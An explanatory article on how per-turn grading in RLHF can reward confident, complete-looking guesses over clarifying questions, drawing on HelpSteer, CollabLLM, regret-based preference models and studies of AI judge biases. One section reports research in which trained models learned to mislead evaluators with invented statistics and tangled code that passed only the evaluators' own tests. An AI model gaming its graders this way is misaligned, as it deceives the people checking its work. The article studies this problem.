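# Why helpfulness judges can prefer an immediate, complete-looking answer over the response that leads to a correct outcome

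## How assistants are trained on grades of single replies

A user writes to an AI assistant, "Plan me a week in Portugal in May." One reply gives a full seven-day plan, guessing that the user is travelling alone and will rent a car. Another reply asks who is coming and how they want to get around.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text in response to what a user types. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. In much of this second stage, a judge (a person or a model used in place of one) reads a reply and grades how helpful it looks, and training makes replies with high grades more likely.

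The judge usually sees only the conversation so far and one new reply, and its score for that reply is called a per-turn grade. The Portugal request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the assistant needs to know. The missing facts would emerge only later, when the user answers the assistant's question or tries to follow the plan. The outcome is what the user has at the end, either a trip that works or a plan they throw away.

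Per-turn grades mostly match outcomes. A clear, correct answer to a clear question earns a high grade and serves the user, and asking a question first would only waste time. Grades and outcomes can differ when the request is unclear, when the results of advice take a while to show, or when the user hoped to learn how to do the task themselves.

### From a judge's pick to a trained assistant

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. In RLHF, the scores derive from people's choices between replies.

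Training starts when developers take a conversation that ends on a user's message, have language models write two possible next replies, and ask a judge which is better. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a public collection of about 40,000 such pairs that they built at the chip company Nvidia. Three to five people judged each pair.

The picks then go into fitting a reward model, a second model that takes in a conversation with a reply at its end and puts out a single score. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, train their reward model this way, adjusting it until the judges' actual picks are as probable as possible under the formula:

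P(judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, each scored together with the conversation before it, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

Suppose seven in ten judges pick the Portugal plan over the question. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85 points in the plan's favour. This gap depends only on the judges' picks, so it is the same whether the plan later suits the user perfectly or proves unsuitable because the user has two toddlers and no driving licence.

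In the last step, the assistant writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the assistant to make higher-scoring replies more likely. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, and the algorithm compared each reply's score with the average of the other three. No user answered these replies, so a clarifying question was scored without the user's answer or the better plan it might have led to. That plan could affect the score only if the judges had it in mind when they made their picks.

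Developers also add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, so that it does not drift into strange text that happens to score well. Even with this penalty, a mild preference among judges can become a strong one in the assistant. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the odds of one reply over another would be the original odds multiplied by e^(score gap ÷ penalty weight). With the gap of 0.85 and a penalty weight of 0.1, an assistant that started out equally likely to plan or to ask would end up several thousand times as likely to plan. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it still shifts the assistant toward planning, and the three judges in ten who wanted the question have very little effect on its behaviour.

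The method works by the usual tests. Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the model's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 87.0. In Arena Hard, an AI judge grades replies to 500 demanding single messages. This is a fair test of whether the training did what its designers intended, but a weak one of whether users were better off, because here too no user responds to the reply.

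Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Developers train the assistant directly on the pairs, making the picked reply more probable and the rejected one less probable. In effect, a reply's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. That score goes into the same Bradley-Terry formula. The pairs still come from judges who saw nothing past the reply.

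AI judges can replace people in picking the preferred replies or in scoring replies while the assistant trains. Two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, use judgements from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Wang and colleagues object that this limits the quality of the data to GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, and that GPT-4 tends to favour replies that resemble its own. They also trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score. On two reward-model benchmarks, the best of these scored about 1.5 to 2 points higher than their best conventional models, but used more than a hundred times as much computation per judgement. A judge that reasons first may well catch more factual errors, but it still has only the text of the conversation to work from.

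Some training rewards correctness directly instead of using a judge's opinion. This is possible where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and competitive programming. Judges' grades matter most for other tasks, including most planning, advice and writing.

Grades cover a single reply largely because comparing two long conversations that differ in many places is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues observe that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Some researchers now compute rewards from later turns instead, but that approach has its own difficulties.

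### What the judge sees and is asked

Commercial developers seldom publish the instructions they give to judges. Wang, Dong and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2* that Meta disclosed using over a million comparisons for Llama 2 but little else about them. HelpSteer2, which Nvidia released in 2024, and its successor HelpSteer3 are useful here because both include their annotators' guidelines, though other companies' guidelines may differ.

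The requests in both datasets come mainly from real people's chats with earlier assistants, but the annotators who grade the replies are different people, hired by contractors. An annotator can't ask the person who wanted the week in Portugal what they needed, and has to guess from the same few words the assistant had.

An annotator reads the conversation up to the user's last message, then two versions of the assistant's next turn. Under both sets of guidelines, the annotator evaluates only that final turn, using the earlier conversation as context. In HelpSteer3, the annotator rates each reply from 1 to 5 on several scales, including correctness and completeness, clarity, and overall helpfulness. The annotator then either chooses one of six verdicts, ranging from the first reply being "much better" to the second being "much better", or rejects both, and explains the decision in a sentence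 or two.

The wording of the correctness scale greatly affects the grade of a reply that asks a question. Top marks require that "the task is completely done and addressed in the response". In HelpSteer2, the bottom mark, 0, goes to replies that are entirely false and to replies that do not attempt the task. Read literally, this gives a sensible clarifying question the same mark as an entirely false answer. Nvidia's team softened the rule in HelpSteer3, where the bottom mark applies to a reply that leaves the task unattempted "for no good reason".

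Both sets of guidelines also make an explicit exception by letting annotators assume that the conversation will continue, and both give the example of a situation where the best reply would be a clarifying question. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators should also generally prefer the reply that deals with an ambiguity in the question. But they should not mark a reply down for ignoring the ambiguity if it follows a natural reading of the request that anyone can understand. An annotator could therefore defend either verdict on the Portugal replies, since the question deals with what is missing, while the plan follows a natural reading and gets the task done.

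Wang and colleagues report that annotators for HelpSteer2 often disagreed at first, and that one of the points they had to settle with their contractor was how to rate helpfulness when the instructions are unclear. After this and other changes, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In HelpSteer3, agreement on preferences reached 0.89, partly because the team discarded outlying verdicts and pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. High agreement gives a clean training signal, but it is poor evidence that the judges were right about the user, because people who lack the same fact can easily agree with one another.

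HelpSteer3 also leaves out requests for medical, legal, financial and insurance advice, which annotators had to flag and skip. There were good reasons for this caution, but it means a reward model can learn little from the dataset about the conversations in which a wrong guess does the most harm.

The exception for clarifying questions can be left out when guidelines for people are adapted for reward models. Wang and colleagues condensed their guidelines into a prompt for the reward models that write critiques. The prompt keeps correctness, completeness, clarity, relevance and level of detail, and calls for scoring "as strict as possible", but does not mention clarifying questions. These models also train on human verdicts, so they could learn the exception from examples, though only to the extent that annotators applied it.

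Developers who build products with language models test them with similar tools. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, includes the *Helpfulness Evaluator*, an AI judge that scores only the most recent turn, with the earlier conversation as context. It uses seven levels from 0 ("Not helpful at all") to 1 ("Above and beyond"), and a reply passes at 0.5. Completeness is one of the five factors it scores on, along with relevance, clarity, actionability and tone.

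The documentation gives the example of a user who asks how to reset a password. A reply that points to the login page scores 0.667, and one with four numbered steps scores 0.833. The same steps with tips on strong passwords, a reminder to check the spam folder and an offer of further help score 1. None of the sample replies asks which account the user means. That is reasonable for a company's own support agent, because the account is with that company. For a general assistant, the same steps would be a guess, and a judge that can't check whether they fit the user's account could still reward them for being thorough. The toolkit includes a separate evaluator for whether the user reached their overall goal, and Strands Agents recommends using the helpfulness score alongside other measures.

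### What developers mean by helpfulness

The written aims of the large developers extend well beyond the next reply. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, a long statement of how it wants its assistant Claude to behave. The full text plays a large part in training Claude, and Anthropic also published a summary, *Claude’s new constitution*. *Claude’s Constitution* distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. Someone who asks for a fix to one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. It also tells Claude to consider the user's unstated preferences, their right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing, including long-term flourishing.

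Anthropic writes that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment", and it does not want Claude to work like that. Its proposed test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve their skills, a finished answer may be the wrong kind of help.

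Under the constitution, Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and should not make too many of its own assumptions about what the user "really" wants. But Askell and Carlsmith also list as faults asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks (those in which the model acts on the user's behalf) and adding needless caveats. So Anthropic wants Claude to judge when to ask, based on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how serious the consequences would be.

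OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five underlying values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of that value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Another value is human agency, which OpenAI explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's interpretation of what the user wants. Where this works, the model would not need to ask some questions.

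In an earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) illustrated the danger of a wrong guess with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI's remedy was for the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the 2026 revision similar to an older text of the Spec in philosophy and in practice. This suggests continuity, though the judgment concerns the whole document rather than this point.

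OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), and Anthropic attaches a similar warning to its constitution. Better instructions for judges can close part of the gap between intent and behaviour, but even a judge given the whole constitution would lack facts about the user, such as whether the traveller to Portugal can drive.

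### When the score and the goal come apart

Researchers call this kind of gap reward misspecification, in which the reward differs from what the designers want, so raising it can make the real result worse. A related idea is the popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a call centre pays its staff for each call they close, they will close more calls, but some of those calls will have ended because the customer gave up.

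Per-turn grades can be wrong for two reasons. The judge may miss an error they could have caught, such as a false train time in the Portugal plan. More expertise, more time and a search engine all help with this, and Nvidia's annotators were free to check facts online. The right grade may also depend on a fact that isn't in the conversation, which even a careful judge can't discover.

Even then, a per-turn grade does not have to be misleading, because the Bradley-Terry formula allows a judge to grade a reply by forecasting its outcome. A judge could consider how many people who send such a message are travelling with children, how badly the plan would fail them, and how little effort it takes to answer one question. If the forecasts were good, the grade would estimate the outcome, and training on it would push the assistant to ask when asking is worth the effort and to answer at once when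 it is not. The HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 guidelines allow such a forecast by letting annotators assume that the conversation continues, but their scale for correctness and completeness directs attention to whether the current reply already does the task.

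## Why well-graded replies can add up to a failed conversation

A programmer asks an AI assistant for a Python function that tokenizes a text file, or splits it into words and punctuation marks. The programmer specifies only the function's name, its one input and the software library to use, NLTK.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) followed two replies to this request to the end of the conversation. Reply A is a complete function with installation instructions. Besides splitting the text, the function makes changes the user didn't ask for. It converts the text to lower case, removes the punctuation and drops stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Reply B contains no code. It asks which version of NLTK the user has, which NLTK tokenizer they want, and whether the function should handle errors such as a missing file. It also states its assumption that the punctuation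 can stay and invites the user to object.

A language model played the user and answered B's questions in a few lines, asking for basic word splitting, simple error handling and no changes to punctuation. The assistant then wrote a short function that passed every test. After reply A, the user had to correct the assistant's assumptions, and the final code still failed because it left out the stop words. The conversation that began with questions also used less text overall.

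### Scoring the two replies

Wu and colleagues, who work at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, scored the two opening replies in several ways.

| Score | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | An AI judge's opinion of the reply alone | A higher |
| Task score | Whether the code in the reply is correct | Zero for both |
| Task score plus efficiency and engagement | The same, with a penalty for length and points for interactivity | B slightly higher |
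| Multiturn-aware reward | The conversation as simulated one, two or three turns past the reply | B much higher, especially at two and three turns |

In ordinary per-turn grading, the helpfulness judge preferred reply A because it looked more well-rounded, but A led to broken code.

An objective test of the code does no better, because A's code is wrong and B has no code to test. Programs that check answers are often used to correct judges' mistakes, but when they check one reply at a time, a reply that asks a question can never score above zero, so at best it ties with a wrong answer and it loses to any answer that happens to be right.

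B leads slightly under the combined score because it is more economical and more engaging, so this lead has nothing to do with the code either. A short, friendly but pointless question could gain in the same way. Only the multiturn-aware reward accounts for the user's answers and the code the assistant wrote after reading them. It is the average conversation-level reward over several simulated continuations, and Wu and colleagues later trained an assistant with it.

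The researchers chose this single case to check that their reward works as intended, so it doesn't show how often such scores disagree. The simulated user also had the full task from the start. In the document-writing version of the experiment, the researchers told the model playing the user to begin with vague or incomplete demands. If the coding version was similar, a guess was more likely to fail there than with a real user who mentions what matters to them. A sharper judge might have caught part of the problem, since removing stop words goes beyond what the user asked for. But no judge could have known from the request how much error handling this user wanted.

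### Adding up the grades

Wu and colleagues describe how a conversation can fail even when every reply in it earns a high grade. In their example, a user wants to write an engaging article. The assistant drafts an introduction and lists some conclusions. Each is useful on its own, but they do not flow together. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone would have helped the article more.

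Repeated wrong guesses can even score higher than a successful conversation. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to any reply that looks like a full answer and 0.4 to a question. An assistant that guesses wrong and then makes two more failed attempts gets three grades of 0.8. An assistant that asks a question and then answers correctly gets 0.4 and 0.8. The failed conversation has both the higher total (2.4 versus 1.2) and the higher average (0.8 versus 0.6).

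In *CollabLLM*, a blog post about the same project, Wu and Galley (2025) suggest that standard RLHF might penalise a clarifying question because it provides no immediate information. They quote the journalist Casey Newton, who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to help him buy groceries on the delivery service Instacart. Newton expected it to ask where he lived and usually shopped, but it began searching for milk at shops in Des Moines, Iowa. Wu and Galley also warn that asking is not always better than answering, because an assistant that keeps asking questions without making progress doesn't meet the user's goal.

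### When a question is worth its cost

A small worked example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a request has two possible readings, and the assistant can either answer on the likelier one or ask the user which they meant. A correct result is worth 1 to the user and a failure is worth 0. The example needs five numbers:

- The likelier reading is right with probability p = 0.6.
- Once the assistant has the right reading, it gets the task right with probability q = 0.9.
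- A question costs the user c = 0.1 in time and effort.
- An answer on the wrong reading costs the user d = 0.2, because they read it and perhaps try it out for nothing.
- A user who gets such an answer notices the problem and comes back with probability r = 0.5. The assistant then answers again on the right reading.

If the assistant asks, it always learns the right reading, and the user pays for the question:

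value of asking = q − c = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80

If it answers at once, there is a 60% chance that it has the right reading. Otherwise the user pays for the misreading, and half of these users come back for a second attempt:

value of answering = pq + (1 − p)(rq − d) = 0.54 + 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.2) = 0.64

Asking is better by 0.16. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives a general rule, which is to ask when

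(1 − p) × [q(1 − r) + d] > c

The left side is the chance of a misreading multiplied by the harm it does. That harm is the successes lost because some users never come back, which is q(1 − r) or 0.45 here, plus 0.2 for wasted effort. So the left side is 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26, well above the penalty of 0.1 for asking the question.

If the other numbers stay the same, the assistant should answer at once whenever the more likely reading has a probability above about 85%. At 95%, answering is worth 0.87 and asking is still worth 0.80. A judge is then right to mark down the question, because nineteen users in twenty would have to answer it unnecessarily.

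The other numbers matter as much as p does, as these variations show:

| Situation | Asking | Answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 0.80 | 0.64 | Ask |
| The likelier reading is 95% probable | 0.80 | 0.87 | Answer |
| Every misread user comes back (r = 1) | 0.80 | 0.82 | Answer |
| The likelier reading is 95% probable, but a misreading costs 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | Ask |
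| One user in five gives up when asked a question | 0.62 | 0.64 | Answer |

When every misread user comes back, guessing is slightly better even though the guess is wrong 40% of the time. This fits many everyday requests, such as a short poem or a rough translation, where the user can quickly spot the misunderstanding and correct it in one line. When a misreading does twice as much harm as a success does good, asking is better even at 95%. OpenAI's "clean up my desktop" example is such a case, because a follow-up message can't restore deleted files.

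The assistant can also answer and state its assumption, as reply B did with the punctuation. "I've assumed you'll rent a car; tell me if not" takes almost no time to read, and it makes a user whose request was misread more likely to notice and less likely to waste time on the plan. If it raised r to 0.9 and cut d to 0.1, answering would be worth 0.82, slightly more than asking. A judge who considers the sentence a needless caveat would mark down the best available reply.

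The example leaves out that real requests often have more than two readings, that a question may not settle which one is right, and that an answer based on the wrong reading is sometimes still useful. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the comparison and uses it in a system called REVOIR. REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much that answer would improve its next action, and subtracts a penalty for asking and answering. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now, including what it could learn from the user's correction.

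REVOIR was tested on 2,000 ambiguous factual questions and on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who has not mentioned that they avoid dairy milk. On the household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, so its advantage came from choosing when to ask as well as from asking.

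On the factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared a setting where the assistant's first answer ended the conversation with one where the user could correct it. In a comparison using a small Llama model, only REVOIR reduced its total number of questions and corrections when corrections were possible, as the rule predicts when r is high. They also found that giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not make it better at deciding when to ask. It asked very few questions and seemed to spend the extra reasoning on its answer. But language models played the users in all these tests, and real people may be less patient with questions or less reliable about sending corrections.

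### What a per-turn grade would have to measure

In the worked example, a per-turn judge could give very different grades depending on what they try to measure. A judge who assumes the likelier reading is right would give the answer 0.9, its chance of being correct on that reading, and the question 0. Nvidia comes close to this approach when it tells annotators not to mark down a reply that follows a natural reading of the request. A judge who allows for the chance that the reading is wrong would give the answer 0.54 and the question 0. This grade for the answer is more accurate, but the judge still prefers the answer, and would do so even if that reading had only a 10% chance of being right. To rank the replies correctly, a judge has to estimate where each one leads, which gives 0.64 for the answer and 0.80 for the question.

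*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning in general. A judge compares two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour, such as a few moves in a game. In chat assistant training, a segment is usually a single reply. Most earlier work assumed that judges prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during that segment. The paper proposes instead that judges prefer the segment with the lower regret, which is how far the segment falls short of the best course available.

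They illustrate the difference with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and the other has just avoided a crash but scraped its side on a wall. The first car has no damage so far, so its partial return is higher, but most people would prefer the second car's driving because the first is about to crash. A full answer that misreads the request is like the first car, since the damage comes only when the user tries to use it. Asking a clarifying question causes a small, immediate inconvenience, like the scrape.

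The definition of regret uses two quantities. V* is the value of the best course available from the current situation. Q* is the value of taking a particular action now and then following the best course from there. The difference between them is called the optimal advantage:

A* = Q* − V*

The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, and regret is the same number with the sign reversed. In the worked example, asking is the best action, so V* is 0.80. The optimal advantage is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 for asking and 0.64 − 0.80 = −0.16 for answering.

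Both theories turn these quantities into a probability of picking one reply over the other, using the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model. A judge who follows regret picks the question only 54% of the time because the gap in regret is small. For a judge who follows partial return, answering brings 0.54 on average during the turn and asking brings −0.10, because the question inconveniences the user now and helps later. This judge picks the answer 65% of the time. The exact percentages depend on the scale of the rewards, but which reply each judge favors does not, and training amplifies that preference.

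### Why grading one turn at a time can be safe

If judges do report optimal advantage, an assistant that chooses the best-graded reply at every turn also does as well as possible over the whole conversation, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. This is because the grade for each turn already includes everything that follows from it. The best action in any situation has a grade of 0, and no action has a higher one. An assistant that asks and then gives the best available answer gets 0 on both turns. An assistant that guesses gets −0.16 and can't make up the loss later, because no grade is positive.

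This matters because developers usually train chat assistants on the score of the current reply alone, as Knox and colleagues note of ChatGPT and of Sparrow, an earlier assistant from DeepMind. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the scores are immediate rewards, and Knox and colleagues call it "an unexplained decision", but it is correct if the scores are optimal advantages, and the algorithm then needs no change. Knox and colleagues suggest that this explains why such training works as well as it does.

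So the problem is that the grades don't account for how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, not that the judge grades one turn at a time. Showing the judge more turns is one way to compensate.

The grades also have to be optimal advantages for the particular assistant being graded. Optimal advantage is calculated as if the best course follows, so a question gets full credit as if the assistant will use the answer well. Some assistants lose track of details as a conversation goes on. If this one got the task right only 70% of the time after asking, instead of 90%, asking would be worth 0.60 and guessing would be better. A judge who imagined a more capable assistant would overrate this one's questions.

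Knowing how conversations turn out is not always enough either, because a choice between two replies records which one did better but not by how much. In the worked example, an immediate answer interprets the request correctly 60% of the time, and the user then does slightly better than if the assistant had asked, because they don't have to deal with a question first. In the other 40% of cases, asking leaves the user better off by an average of 0.55. A judge who saw both outcomes and always picked the better one would favour answering immediately in 60% of cases, although asking is better on average. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score the guess higher.

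Knox and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this point. Suppose a safe option is worth 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who always picks the better outcome ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so we can't tell from any number of picks whether the gamble is worth taking. We can recover some of this information if judges pick less consistently when the difference is small than when it is large. If the judge in the worked example picked according to the Bradley-Terry curve, the question would win about 54% of the time. Judging the decision instead of its outcome avoids the problem entirely, because a lucky guess then scores no higher than an unlucky one.

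Training the assistant to maximise the sum of the existing reward model's scores over the whole conversation would not reliably fix the problem either. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves all the judges' picks equally probable, but it can change which conversation has the higher total. In the earlier example, the failed conversation had three replies and won by 2.4 to 1.2 against a conversation with two. If the reward model gave every reply 2 points less, the failed conversation would lose by −3.6 to −2.8. Whether the assistant learns to prolong conversations or cut them short would therefore depend on the amount added to or subtracted from every score, which the judges' picks do not determine.

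Knox and colleagues observed this effect in simulations in their 2023 paper. They generated artificial preferences that followed regret, learned approximate optimal advantages from them in 90 small grid worlds, and compared two ways of using these scores. One method picked the action with the best score at each step, and the other added the scores up over time as if they were rewards. The two differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict the better method from whether the task should end and whether the agent could gain points by repeating a loop. In a conversation, such a loop might be a wrong answer, a complaint, and an apology with another wrong answer.

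### Whether people judge this way

Knox and colleagues also tested in 2022 which theory better describes people's choices. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move costs a dollar or two depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After playing the game, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of short drives and said which drive in each pair they preferred. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, leaving 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

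Regret predicted these choices better than partial return. On choices held back from fitting, regret had a prediction error of 0.57 and partial return had 0.62, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.69. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the choices participants actually made. The difference is modest, and both theories leave much of people's behaviour unexplained.

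A more direct test used pairs of drives with the same difference in immediate earnings. Participants tended to prefer the drive that left the van better placed to finish the job, with correlations of at least 0.3. This should not have happened if people cared only about partial return, which ignores where the van ends up. When there were few preferences to learn from, reward functions learned by assuming regret also led to near-perfect driving more often than those learned by assuming partial return. With more preferences, both assumptions led to near-perfect driving, although regret usually kept a small advantage.

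The experiment shows that people can take the future into account when they grade a short stretch of behaviour, without being shown what happens next. But the delivery game made this much easier than a conversation does. Participants could see the whole map, including the sheep and the destination. They had learned what everything was worth, and the van always went where they expected. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. This makes it a reasonable test of imperfect judges, but those judges still had all the relevant facts. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes people can tell good decisions from bad ones, and that this is less true where people have less expertise.

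An annotator who grades the Portugal plan has no such map. They can estimate how likely the plan is to suit a typical user, though a confident, finished look may distort that estimate. They have much less to go on in estimating how many users would notice a problem in time, or how much a bad plan would harm those who did not. A developer could measure some of this from usage records, for instance by counting how often users come back to correct a first answer, and give judges the figures along with the replies. Without those figures, two annotators with equally good judgement could disagree about whether misread users usually come back, and in the worked example that alone would lead them to opposite verdicts.

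## What makes an answer look complete to a judge

A seven-day plan for Portugal makes dozens of claims about trains, opening hours and driving times. Checking them all could take an hour, so a judge with many replies to grade will check a few and estimate whether the rest are correct. The judge can quickly see how long the plan is, how much of the request it covers, how neat the layout is, how confident it sounds, and whether it asks the user any questions.

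People take shortcuts in the same way when they grade computer programs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that students with Python experience judged a program mainly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, without large or complicated inputs. They also often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. This is a sensible use of ten minutes, but graders can end up approving a program that passes easy tests and avoids familiar mistakes but fails on harder inputs.

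### Training on the verdicts of hurried judges

Wen and colleagues then tested what happens when a model trains on verdicts like these, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the question-answering task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average.

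The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, with RLHF. For question answering, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. No large collection of human verdicts existed for the programming task, so the researchers gave the model a point for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

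People then evaluated the models' output on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether it came from before or after training. For question answering, 35 people hired online could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. For programming, ten students could run the code and had ten minutes. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted | Change in approval |
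|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Question answering, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The third column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

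Before the model was trained, evaluators choosing between two possible answers did only a little better than a coin flip, which has a 50% error rate. After training with the task-specific reward, they did worse. They had only three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which take roughly 15 minutes to read. Carelessness does not explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs.

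After training, the model's outputs were harder to fault. Its invented evidence had sometimes been nonsensical, and it might start an argument defending one answer and end it defending the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set but every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it often failed an evaluator's first test.

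Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since the training algorithm improved the models when the reward was accurate.

### A dispute about the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how realistic this training was in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code that the question-answering reward models scored arguments about a passage they never received. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of these extracts lacked enough information to answer the question. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could only improve the argument.

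They reran the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the gain, but the newer model or the reasoning also made some difference. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

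Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the programming task. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably inflated. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information.

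This criticism weakens the claim that standard training normally produces such answers, but not the findings about people, because the evaluators had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. For an underspecified request, however, the faulty set-up is close to ordinary conditions, because the assistant and the judge both lack something they need to know. The model in the experiment could not reply that its extract was too short, whereas a chat assistant can ask for what is missing.

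### How AI judges react to length and layout

Researchers can test an AI judge by changing one feature of an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with five models, all now at least a generation old. In one set of 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another set, both answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used markdown formatting (headings, bold text and bullet points). An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other.

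| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Layout had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, for which length mattered slightly more. To test whether markdown simply reads better, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The human sample is tiny, but those four judges chose markdown much more often than the people did.

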